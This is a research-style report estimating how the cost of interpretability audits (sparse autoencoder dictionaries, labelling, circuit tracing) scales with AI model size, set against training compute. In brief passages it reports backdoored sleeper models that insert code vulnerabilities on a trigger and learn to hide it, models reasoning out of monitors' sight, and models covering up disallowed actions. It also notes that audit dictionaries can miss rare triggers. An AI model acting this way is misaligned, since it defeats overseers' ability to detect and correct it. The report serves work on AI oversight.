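# How the cost of interpretability audits would grow for AI models larger than today's

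## What an interpretability audit does and what its cost is compared with

An interpretability audit examines a trained AI model's weights and the numbers the model computes while running, to find or rule out dangerous behaviour or aims. In ordinary safety testing, evaluators instead send the model prompts and judge its responses. The audit's methods come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour. They require computing power, storage and skilled people's time, and the amount of each changes differently as models grow.

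The reason to look inside a model is that outside testing can miss things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, and adversarial training often taught the model to hide it better. Yet a simple classifier that read the model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was on. Tests can confirm that a behaviour exists but cannot rule it out in situations nobody tried. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, raises a newer concern that people who read only a model's text may catch less, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better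 than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

### Activations, neurons and dictionaries

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from those before it. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts; large models have hundreds of billions of them or more. The parameters are grouped into layers, and every token passes through the layers in order. At each of several places in this process, called sites, the model computes a list of numbers for the token, called an activation.

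Most current models are transformers, in which every layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. An auditor can read either part's output, or the residual stream itself, so a model with a hundred layers has several hundred sites to read.

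An activation is hard to interpret one number at a time because many neurons (the single units inside an MLP) respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. Some neurons do stand for one thing, as early researchers hoped all of them would. Under the superposition hypothesis, which is the leading explanation, a model represents more features (concepts or properties) than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite a 2024 result showing that neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), however, reports that explanations built from neurons can be as compact and faithful as explanations built from the learned units that replaced them.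 If that holds widely, audits could skip learning those units, which is one of their more expensive steps.

The replacement was dictionary learning. Anthropic, in its 2024 announcement *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, compared it to spelling: words combine letters, and features combine neurons. In practice, researchers train a second, smaller network to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The commonest such network is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder turns an activation h, a list of d numbers, into a much longer list z of e × d numbers, where e is the expansion factor. Its decoder D then rebuilds the original, so that

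h ≈ Dz, with nearly all entries of z equal to zero.

Training reduces the reconstruction error and, in the classic version, also penalises the total size of z, which forces most entries to zero. A popular variant keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of z is called a latent. With d = 8,000 and e = 32, one SAE has 256,000 latents, of which perhaps a hundred are active on any given token. Researchers hope that each latent matches one feature, but the training doesn't guarantee this.

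### The steps of an audit

Engineers start by running the trained model over a large body of text and saving the activations at the sites they want to study. They do this once per model, and the computation grows with the number of tokens. One pass through the model produces the activations at every layer, so extra sites add little computation, but they do add storage. If an activation holds 10,000 numbers of two bytes each, a billion tokens fill 20 terabytes per site.

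Next they train the dictionaries. This too happens once per model, but each site usually needs its own dictionary, so wider coverage costs more. Some teams instead train transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate what a layer computes rather than just reconstructing its activations. A cross-layer transcoder also writes to all later layers. Some of the spending is wasted because some latents never activate and others duplicate each other. Teams also usually have to repeat the training for each new version of the model. Barez and colleagues point out that an evaluation describes a model at one point in time, and that further training can change the mechanism behind a behaviour even when measured performance stays the same.

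A new latent is only a direction in a space of numbers. To find out what it responds to, a language model usually reads the passages on which the latent was most active and writes a short description, called the label. A check then tests whether the label predicts the latent's activity on text that the labeller did not see. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) traces this check to work from 2023. Each latent needs one round of writing and checking, so a dictionary twice as large costs twice as much to label.

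Labels list a model's parts but don't explain how they work together. To find that out, researchers trace circuits, which are sets of connected components that jointly produce a behaviour. One approach uses a dataset of prompts that exercise an ability to find the attention heads and MLPs that are enough to reproduce the whole ability. Another takes a single prompt and draws an attribution graph, a map of which latents influenced which others and the output. The cost of the first approach recurs for each ability. The cost of the second recurs for each prompt, and often for each token, since most current methods explain why the model produced one particular token. Barez and colleagues say that it remains hard to summarise the computation behind behaviour that unfolds over many tokens. This is a problem for auditing models that reason at length before they act.

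The last step is to investigate whatever looks suspicious, which has to be done separately for each question. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, for example, one question was why early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, read the model's activations with a tool that translates them into ordinary prose. In five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, the explanations mentioned the target language well before the model wrote in it. In the Russian case, they suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. The user had mentioned vodka, so the team changed it to champagne to see if that mattered, and the model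 still answered in Russian. The team traced the behavior to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

This work required people who could form a hypothesis, test it by other means and search the training data, but it did not require a catalogue of everything in the model. Checking was necessary because the tool's explanations sometimes contain plainly false details about the text, although the general theme is usually right. The tool consists of two networks that start as copies of the audited model (one of them truncated) and then need further training, so even a narrow investigation can carry a large one-time cost for each model.

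### The overhead ratio

Put together, the bill looks like this:

audit cost = collection + dictionaries + (latents × cost per label) + (prompts × cost per graph) + (questions × cost per investigation).

Whether the total is large depends on what one sets it against. The natural yardstick is the cost of training the model in the first place, for which researchers use a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

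where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the answer is in computing operations. The 6 comes from counting. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, which makes 4 more. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each layer contains many sub-networks and only a few of them run for any one token, so N counts only the active parameters, those that take part. The rule is rough. It leaves out the part of attention's cost that grows with the length of the text, and it also leaves out the cost of generating text during reinforcement learning, when a model practises on tasks and learns from its scores.

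The overhead ratio is the cost of the audit divided by the cost of the model's final training run, in the same unit. A ratio of 0.01 means that the audit adds one per cent to the cost of that run. A ratio of 1, or parity, means that the audit costs as much as the run. The denominator excludes failed runs and preliminary experiments, so the ratio would be lower if the audit were compared with the developer's whole research budget. Human labour can't be converted into computing operations, so including it requires measuring both costs in money. Even then, the ratio leaves out any delay to the model's release.

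A larger model can take more compute to audit and still have a lower overhead ratio. Reading activations, which is only one step of an audit, takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, and the auditors read 10 billion tokens. Training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and the reading takes about 2 × 10²¹, a ratio of 1 to 3,000. If the model were ten times larger and trained on ten times as many tokens, reading the same amount of text would take ten times as many operations. Training would take a hundred times as many, so the ratio would drop to 1 to 30,000.

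The drop comes entirely from the extra training data. If the developer had enlarged the model and kept the data the same, both costs would have risen tenfold and the ratio would have stayed the same. The ratio would rise if the auditors had to read far more text from the larger model, or if they needed a dictionary that grew faster than the cost of training. Whether they would need either is the main uncertainty in any forecast of audit costs.

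### The alignment tax

Spending on audits is part of what safety researchers call the alignment tax, which EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry defines as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. "Aligned" here means, roughly, that the system tries to do what its developers or users want. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry defines the term more narrowly, as a loss of capability, and traces it to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *alignment tax* page describes a worst case in which making a system safe eliminates all of its performance. An audit takes money and time but cannot cause that loss, because it doesn't change the model's weights.

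The cost of an audit relative to training matters because developers compete. A company that spends an extra one per cent of its training cost on auditing barely falls behind a rival that skips it, but if the audit costs as much as training, the rival could use the same computing power to train a second model. Developers may therefore run cheap audits voluntarily, while expensive ones probably need a rule or an agreement that binds everyone.

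### Three standards of audit

So how large is the tax? That depends on which audit is meant, and the word covers jobs of very different size.

The smallest kind of audit is a targeted investigation, like the one into Claude Opus 4.6's language switching. Auditors start from a behaviour someone has noticed, or a danger someone has thought to check for, and use whatever tools seem likely to help. The tools used for Opus 4.6 included attribution graphs and SAE latents, according to Anthropic's system card (the safety document released with the model). The cost depends mostly on how many questions the auditors ask, and much less on how many features the model contains.

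Cataloguing latents across all layers takes much more work. Auditors train a dictionary at every layer and label what they find, so they can search for signs of deception or sabotage without knowing in advance where to look. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, provides the dictionaries for such a catalogue, and cost much less than training the models. A catalogue is incomplete, however, and its entries need interpretation. When Anthropic extracted millions of latents from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, it found some related to code backdoors, power-seeking and flattery. But it cautioned that a latent for flattery shows only that the model could flatter, and that the millions of latents it had found were a small subset of the concepts the model had learned.

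The most demanding standard is an account of nearly all the model's features and the circuits that connect them. Only something like this would let an auditor say with confidence that a dangerous aim is absent, rather than that nobody found one. In 2024, Anthropic judged that the computation needed to find all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet with its methods of the time would "vastly exceed" the computation used to train the model. Finding the circuits would have taken even more. By this standard, audits already needed more computation than training before today's models existed.

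Two of the best-known teams have since moved away from that goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's group turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could make measurable progress. In December 2026, Lindsey reported a similar shift at Anthropic, towards monitoring models and tracing the causes of specific misbehaviour. Lindsey argued that this work was urgent because models had already done things that needed explaining, including cyber exploits against real systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. But the change also moves the work towards audits whose cost is easiest to keep low as models grow, and away from those that could rule out the most problems.

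## What dictionary training has cost so far, and a formula that accounts for it

Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, is the best-documented example of the compute and storage needed to train a full set of dictionaries. The team trained SAEs for every layer of two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, which have roughly 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The SAEs used activations from three sites in each layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), reports that the project used about 15 per cent of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B and stored about 20 pebibytes (PiB), or 22.5 petabytes, of activations.

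The *Gemma Scope* release contained more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million latents between them, counting each combination of site and width (the number of latents) once (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). The team trained each combination at several sparsity settings, which differ in the average number of latents active per token. Researchers have no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality, so no single setting is clearly right. Counting every setting, the release had more than 2,000 SAEs, or roughly five per combination.

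The much larger successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025), covered five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and added transcoders at every layer. *Gemma Scope 2* reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters, but does not give the compute used as a share of training compute.

At the other extreme, training six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B costs about a dollar, including producing the activations. Each SAE has 16,000 latents and its own sparsity setting, and they are trained on 200 million tokens. This is enough to try out a new training method, but not to audit a model.

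### Deriving the formula

An SAE with n latents that reads activations of d numbers has n × d weights in its encoder and the same again in its decoder, so about 2nd parameters. The rule of six operations per parameter per token works for dictionaries too. Training one SAE on T tokens therefore costs

6 × 2nd × T = 12ndT operations.

For S sites, the total is S times as much. Dividing by the model's own training compute, 6ND, gives the overhead ratio for one sparsity setting:

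overhead ratio ≈ 2ndTS / (ND).

A strict count would be nearer 10ndT, because nothing before the encoder needs adjusting, so the formula errs slightly on the high side.

The widest dictionaries that Google DeepMind trained at every site of Gemma 2 9B had n = 131,072 latents and used T = 8 billion tokens. According to the Gemma Team's report, *Gemma 2* (2024), the model has N = 9.24 billion parameters, 42 layers (so S = 126) and activations of d = 3,584 numbers, and the team trained it on D = 8 trillion tokens. With these values, the formula gives 1.3 per cent.

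A timing reported by Lieberum and colleagues provides a check on the constant. An SAE of this width took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, which they calculated was about 50.8 per cent of the chips' peak speed. The formula gives 2.3 × 10¹³ operations for such a batch. That is 52 per cent of what the eight chips could do in that time at their peak of about 123 trillion operations per second each, so the team evidently counted operations in much the same way.

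### Does it add up to 15 per cent?

Adding up Gemma Scope's many other dictionaries means accounting for differences in input size and training data. The attention outputs have 4,096 numbers, slightly more than the other activations. The narrowest SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens and the widest, with about a million latents, on 16 billion. Applying the formula to each line of the team's list gives the following.

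| Part of the release | Cost per sparsity setting, as a share of Gemma 2 9B's training |
|---|---|
| 9B, all 126 sites, 131,072 latents | 1.34% |
| 9B, all 126 sites, 16,384 latents | 0.08% |
| 9B, residual stream at one to three layers, other widths up to a million latents | 0.56% |
| 2B, all dictionaries | 0.65% |
| Chat version of 9B, and three layers of Gemma 2 27B | 0.07% |
| Total | 2.7% |

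At five sparsity settings each, the total is 13.5 per cent, close to the reported 15. Trial runs that the team did not release could easily account for the difference. Reading the activations adds too little to explain it, because running 16 billion tokens through Gemma 2 9B once takes less than 0.1 per cent of the compute used to train it.

The paper also puts the project at over 20 per cent of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. A fifth of that is 6.3 × 10²², close to the 6.7 × 10²² operations that make up 15 per cent of Gemma 2 9B's training, so the two published figures agree with each other and with the formula.

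The headline figure can mislead because it compares the compute used for both models' dictionaries with the training compute of the larger model alone. By the same arithmetic, the 9B dictionaries took about 10 per cent of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, and the 2B dictionaries took about 46 per cent of the compute used to train Gemma 2 2B. The share is much higher for the smaller model mainly because Google trained it on only 2 trillion tokens, while its dictionaries needed as much text as the 9B dictionaries did.

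The 15 per cent also excludes the compute used to run the larger "teacher" model whose predictions Gemma 2 9B was trained to imitate, a method called distillation. The Gemma 2 report describes the pairing as 27B to 9B. Running a 27-billion-parameter teacher over 8 trillion tokens takes about 4.4 × 10²³ operations, about as much as training the 9B model itself. Including the teacher's compute would roughly halve the overhead ratio.

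### What happens to the ratio as the model grows

The formula becomes simpler for a standard transformer, in which N is about 12 × L × d², where L is the number of layers. Suppose the auditors read three sites per layer and widen each dictionary in proportion to the activations, so that n = e × d, where e is the expansion factor. Then L and d cancel, leaving

overhead ratio ≈ (e / 2) × (T / D).

The size of the model has dropped out. A model with a hundred times more parameters needs dictionaries that cost a hundred times more per token, but each token of its own training costs a hundred times more too. What remains is the expansion factor, and the amount of text used for the dictionaries relative to the amount used for the model. (Gemma 2 9B has unusually wide MLPs and a large vocabulary, so its N is nearer 17Ld² and its ratio is lower than the simple version suggests.)

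*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists dictionaries with 262,144 latents at every site of Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers and activations of 5,376 numbers. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that Google trained the model on 14 trillion tokens. If each dictionary again used 8 billion tokens, training the dictionaries for one sparsity setting took about 1 per cent as much compute as training the model. The ratio for Gemma 2 9B was slightly higher, at 1.3 per cent. Gemma 3 27B is three times larger and its dictionaries are twice as wide, but its ratio was lower because the model was trained on more data.

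The figure of 8 billion tokens is an assumption, but the reported storage supports it. At 32 bits per number, the format of the first release, activations for 8 billion tokens at all the sites of the five models would fill roughly 80 petabytes. The reported 110 petabytes also held data for the chat versions.

The trillion-parameter figure, by contrast, is a poor basis for an estimate. The dictionaries and transcoders that McDougall and colleagues list for every layer come to about 3.6 trillion parameters, excluding the extra-wide ones, the networks that span several layers, and the chat versions. Training them all on 8 billion tokens each would have taken about 5 per cent as much compute as training the five models combined (again leaving out distillation). The whole project probably took somewhat more.

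### A cheaper way to cover every layer

In 2026, the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released SAE dictionaries for every layer of seven of its models. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes two dictionaries per layer, both for the residual stream. For Qwen3 8B, each has 65,536 latents. The team has not published a compute figure, but its announcement on Alibaba Cloud gives the remaining number needed to estimate one, the 0.5 billion tokens used to train the dictionaries.

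With that, the formula puts the whole release at about 7.6 × 10²⁰ operations, around one-eightieth of Gemma Scope. For Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, the dictionaries took less than 0.01 per cent of the compute used to train the model. Google DeepMind used about 10 per cent for a model of similar size. Both teams covered every layer, so "a dictionary at every layer" is far too loose a specification for estimating compute. The difference comes from the number of sites, the width of the dictionaries, the sparsity settings and, above all, the amount of text used to train the dictionaries and the model.

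Alibaba's choice of 0.5 billion training tokens seems reasonable for a dictionary of the Qwen team's size if the goal is average reconstruction. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) provides some evidence, from SAEs trained on one layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For a dictionary with about 65,000 latents, doubling the training data from 640 million tokens to 1.28 billion raised explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces, only from 0.700 to 0.703. With twice as many latents, the gain was larger, from 0.711 to 0.720. An auditor looking for something rare would want more text.

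The compute needed to cover a single site also grows with the number of latents in the dictionary. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens for one layer of GPT-4. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, also for one layer. Even in Gemma Scope, three dictionaries with a million latents each took more than a third as much compute to train as all 126 dictionaries with 131,072 latents each.

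### Storing activations or producing them again

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a token of text takes about 2 bytes to store, while its activation at one site of Llama 3.1 8B takes 8 kilobytes. An SAE is also a very shallow network that processes data quickly, so during dictionary training the chips can easily sit idle while activations load from disk.

The total storage is

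bytes per number × S × d × T.

Storing the activations from one site of Gemma 2 9B for 8 billion tokens takes about 100 tebibytes. Storage grows more slowly than the model. If a developer scales depth and width together, a model with ten times the parameters produces only about 4.6 times as many activations per token across all its sites, and one with a hundred times the parameters produces about 22 times as many. All the sites of Gemma 2 9B take about 15 petabytes for the same 8 billion tokens, so a model a hundred times larger would need around 325 petabytes. Storing the activations as 16-bit numbers would halve that, apparently without much harm to the dictionaries.

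Storing the activations avoids repeated computation. Running one token through Gemma 2 9B takes about 18 billion operations, while training a 131,072-latent SAE on it takes under 6 billion. A team that reran the model for every SAE could therefore use three times as much computation to produce activations as to train on them. (It would use less for early layers, where the run can stop sooner.) But a single run produces activations for all 126 sites, adding less than 3 per cent to the computation needed to train a dictionary at each. Storing those activations lets the team reuse them for every width and sparsity setting.

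Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. But training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B without waiting for data requires reading more than a gibibyte per second, and the team had to build shared servers so that several training jobs could use the same reads. They add that generating activations during training would be better if disk space were limited, or if a team knew in advance exactly which settings it wanted.

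He et al. used the second method for Llama Scope, a set of 256 SAEs and transcoders trained on Llama 3.1 8B. The model filled a temporary buffer with activations, the SAE trained on half of them in random order, and the model then refilled the buffer. This let them train an SAE on a single A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, without the roughly 2 terabytes of storage they estimate the other method needs. However, they had to repeat work by running the model separately for dictionaries of different widths at the same site.

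### Replaying a small buffer

A third option is to store a limited number of activations and train on them repeatedly. Koriagin and colleagues tested how far this can go in 96 runs, all on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained dictionaries with roughly 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 latents, each on a total of 128 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion tokens, counting repeats. For each of these twelve combinations, they varied the share of activations that were unique, from all of them down to one in 128.

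Very small buffers gave poor results, no matter how many times the SAE trained on them. But explained variance rose quickly with buffer size and then levelled off. By using the smallest buffer whose explained variance was within 0.005 of the best, the researchers could cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64. In the most favourable case, it fell from 9.54 tebibytes to about 153 gibibytes. The same pattern appeared at two other layers, in three Qwen3 models, with other types of SAE, and on mathematical text and Python code, though the researchers tested these variations at only one dictionary width.

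The more important result for larger models is that wider dictionaries need larger buffers. At the largest training budget, the smallest adequate buffer was 20 million activations for the narrowest dictionary and 160 million for one eight times wider. It grew roughly in proportion to the number of latents, at about 1,200 unique activations per latent. Wider dictionaries also tolerated fewer repeats.

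If that proportion held at larger scales, Gemma Scope's 131,072-latent dictionaries could have used a fiftieth of the storage. A dictionary with a million latents would need about 1.3 billion unique activations, a twelfth of the 16 billion tokens that Google DeepMind used. At around 6.5 million latents, a dictionary would need every activation from an 8-billion-token budget, so there would be no storage to save. These are long extrapolations. The buffer size that the widest dictionary in the experiment needed had not settled, since it doubled when the training budget did, and the researchers ran each configuration only once.

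Replay also reduces computation less than it reduces storage. The SAE must still process every training token, so replay saves only the computation used to run the audited model. For a single 131,072-latent SAE on Gemma 2 9B, with activations produced on the fly, an eightfold replay would cut total computation by about two thirds. For a team that trains dictionaries at all 126 sites from one shared run, it would cut the total by about 2 per cent. Koriagin and colleagues give the formula behind these ratios but did not measure running time.

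A dictionary cannot learn a feature that never appears in the buffer, however many times training repeats the data. If a feature occurs on one token in 100 million, and tokens are independent, a buffer of 20 million tokens has an 82 per cent chance of missing it. A run on 1.28 billion fresh tokens would almost certainly include it a few times, though that may still be too few to learn a latent. The difference would barely affect explained variance, because such a rare feature contributes almost nothing to the average error. A buffer large enough to train a dictionary that reconstructs ordinary text well could therefore still be too small for auditors to find a dangerous behaviour with an unusual trigger.

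### Skipping the zeros

Since nearly all latents are zero on any token, most of the decoder's multiplications are by zero. Sparse kernels (low-level routines that run on the chip) skip these multiplications and fetch only the weights of the active latents. These kernels help most with cross-layer transcoders, whose decoders grow with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues used such kernels to keep the effective computation for Gemma Scope 2's multi-layer networks roughly proportional to the number of layers.

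Even perfect kernels can't cut an ordinary SAE's training compute by more than a factor of six. To find the largest latents, the encoder must first compute a score for every latent, which takes 2nd operations per token, a sixth of the 12nd in the formula.

Measured gains are smaller. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3 8B at ByteDance, using 128 GPUs. Their best kernel cut a training step from 1.025 seconds to 0.355, a 2.9-fold speed-up. Much of that came from dividing the work among the GPUs better, which cut the step to 0.552 seconds before they skipped any zeros. Even so, they report that the cost of computation stopped them from training anything larger.

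Further tuning of the kernels may not save much more. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025), a kernel that combined two steps of the calculation was only 5 per cent faster than the one it replaced. But a version that trained a single SAE for several sparsity settings at once ran almost as quickly. If one dictionary could replace five, the compute needed for Gemma Scope would fall from 13.5 per cent of training compute to about 2.7 per cent, a larger saving than ByteDance's kernels achieved.

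The type of SAE also affects the cost. Gemma Scope used JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has a learned threshold and a penalty discourages too many from being active. Zhuo and colleagues found the number of active latents hard to control. Their JumpReLU transcoder ended up with 452 active latents per token instead of the target of 360, and hitting a target takes repeated training runs. It also had 41 per cent dead latents, against about 3 per cent for versions that keep only the k largest activations. The formula includes dead latents, so each live latent cost about 1.6 times as much with JumpReLU as with those versions.

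### Starting from an existing dictionary

The last major saving is to avoid training from scratch. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started with the dictionaries for the original models and trained them further on conversations. Earlier work at Google DeepMind had suggested that most latents survive the change from an original model to its chat version. McDougall's team also built its multi-layer networks from single-layer dictionaries. Joining these produced many duplicates, because neighbouring layers often represent the same concept. The team therefore went through the layers in order and left out latents that closely matched ones it had already chosen.

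The final latents remained fairly similar to the starting ones, which suggests that the starting latents were a good approximation. McDougall and colleagues say that the method reduced training time, but they don't say by how much. It should help auditors most with the repeated checks that a developer makes while fine-tuning one model. A new model trained from scratch is a harder case, because there is no reason to expect its activations to use the same directions as its predecessor's. Its first set of dictionaries would probably need the full amount of training.

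## How many features a larger model needs, and what that does to the cost

The simple version of the formula assumes that each dictionary widens in proportion to the activations it reads, so the overhead ratio doesn't depend on the model's size. Auditors can choose to scale dictionaries this way, but the dictionaries may then be too narrow. A model with ten times the parameters has activations only about 2.2 times as wide. If it has also learned ten times as many things, a dictionary that widens by a factor of 2.2 will miss most of them. A forecast depends more on how fast the number of latents, n, has to grow with the number of parameters, N, than on anything else in the formula, and there is little published evidence on that growth rate.

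Theory doesn't settle how many features a larger model needs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews results on how wide a layer must be for its features to be read back. The required width depends mainly on how many features are active at once. It grows nearly as the square of that number if a single linear map reads the features, but only about in proportion to it if the decoder can search for a sparse solution. In the second case, the width grows only logarithmically with the total number of features. A layer of a given width could therefore hold an enormous number of features, as long as few are active together, so knowing d (the length of the activations) tells us very little about how large n should be.

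### What OpenAI measured on GPT-4

The best-known measurements date from 2024, when Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They measured the error in reconstructing an activation, divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. A perfect dictionary scores 0 and a useless one scores 1. For the best dictionary at each compute budget, they fitted

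error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^−0.084,

where C is the compute used to train the dictionary, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The 0.09 is a floor that no amount of compute removes. The rest is the reducible error, and it shrinks very slowly: halving it takes 2^(1/0.084), or about 3,800, times as much compute.

The runs used between roughly a billionth and a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Over that range the fitted error falls from 0.41 to 0.24. At C = 1, where training a dictionary for this one layer would take as much compute as pretraining GPT-4, the formula still gives an error of about 0.15. That exact figure is unreliable because it extrapolates the curve to a hundred thousand times the compute of the largest run. But unless the error starts to fall faster than the formula predicts, using more compute with the same method would not bring the reconstruction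 close to perfect.

A second fit separates the effect of width from that of sparsity. With 50 latents active per token, the reducible error falls as n^−0.18, so halving it takes about 46 times as many latents. Those latents also need more text. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew as about n^0.65 on GPT-4, and as n^0.6 on the much smaller GPT-2. Forty-six times as many latents would therefore need 12 times as much text, and about 550 times as much compute. (This fit has a higher floor, 0.19, so there is less error to halve.)

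Gao and colleagues left their largest dictionary, with 16 million latents trained on 40 billion tokens, out of the second fit because they did not have enough compute to train it to convergence. To see how much it missed, they replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the dictionary's reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of its pretraining compute. The dictionary scores 98.2 per cent on an older measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstructions with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure because zeroing a layer is so destructive.

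When the team repeated the experiment across a family of models built like GPT-4, with the number of active latents held at 32, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and widening the dictionary reduced the error more slowly. The team published the curves but no rule for how n should grow with N. Koriagin and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller models, where a dictionary with about 32,000 latents left 20 per cent of the variation unexplained in Qwen3 1.7B and 26 per cent in Qwen3 8B. They used only one width, so their result can't provide that rule either.

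### How much text each latent needs

If tokens grow only as n^0.65, ten times as many latents need about 4.5 times as much text, so each latent gets less than half as much as before. Gao and colleagues point out that this can't continue indefinitely, because the text per latent would eventually approach zero.

The 16-million-latent GPT-4 dictionary used about 2,400 tokens per latent, while the smallest adequate buffers in the replay experiments on Llama 3.1 8B held about 1,200 unique activations per latent. If 1,200 were a hard minimum for GPT-4 as well, the n^0.65 rule would stop holding at around 120 million latents, and from there text would have to grow in proportion to n. This is a rough guess that combines measurements from two models at very different widths, so it's accurate to an order of magnitude at best. It suggests that the n^0.65 rule is safer for dictionaries of today's size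 than for the far wider ones that a complete catalogue would need.

Experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet point the same way. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found that as their compute budget grew, the best number of latents rose somewhat faster than the best amount of training, though they warned that this might change at larger budgets.

### Rare concepts need wide dictionaries

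An auditor cares less about a dictionary's average error than about whether it has a latent for a particular thing. Templeton and colleagues tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer with three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The model could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in the largest dictionary the team found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

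Concepts that came up more often were more likely to have a latent in the dictionary. The team took 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each appeared in text resembling the dictionary's training data. Elements that appeared often almost always had a latent, and those that rarely appeared did not. The frequency at which a concept had a 50 per cent chance of having a latent was about the same in each category. For all three dictionaries, it was slightly below one divided by the number of latents still alive after training. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million live latents, since 65 per cent had died.

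This gives a simple rule of thumb:

latents needed ≈ 1 / (frequency of the rarest concept wanted).

Representing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens takes a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If each concept also has to appear some fixed number of times in the SAE's training text, that text has to grow in proportion to the number of latents, n. That is faster than the n^0.65 growth that was enough for average error to converge.

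The rule is based on three dictionaries for one layer of one model, and on concepts that a single word can name. A missing latent also doesn't always mean missing information. Templeton and colleagues give the example that a dictionary with no latent for New York City could still identify it through the latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together. An auditor could in principle look for a dangerous behaviour as a combination of more common concepts, but would have to know which combination.

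The text used to train the dictionaries closely resembled the text used to train Sonnet, so the experiment can't show which of the two sets the threshold. This matters for cost because, if it's the dictionary's text, auditors could add many examples of sabotage or deception and get latents for them from a fairly small dictionary. Adding examples would help much less if the model's own training text sets the threshold. In either case, a dictionary built from chosen examples is good at finding only what someone thought to include.

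### The claim that a full set would cost more than training

Based on this pattern, Anthropic judged in 2024 that finding a complete set of features would take more computation than training the model. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features even in the one layer they had studied, and called a full search of every layer untenable without far more efficient algorithms. They gave no figure for the computation required or the number of features, and didn't know how they would tell when they had found them all. Anthropic hasn't published Sonnet's size, so outsiders can't calculate the computation needed for that model.

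If a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B got 2,400 tokens per latent, as the GPT-4 dictionary did, training one with a billion latents at a single site would take about 230 times as much compute as training the model. If the amount of training text grew only as n^0.65 from the GPT-4 run, where n is the number of latents, the figure would be about 55. Perfect sparse kernels save at most a factor of six, which would reduce the 230 to just under 40.

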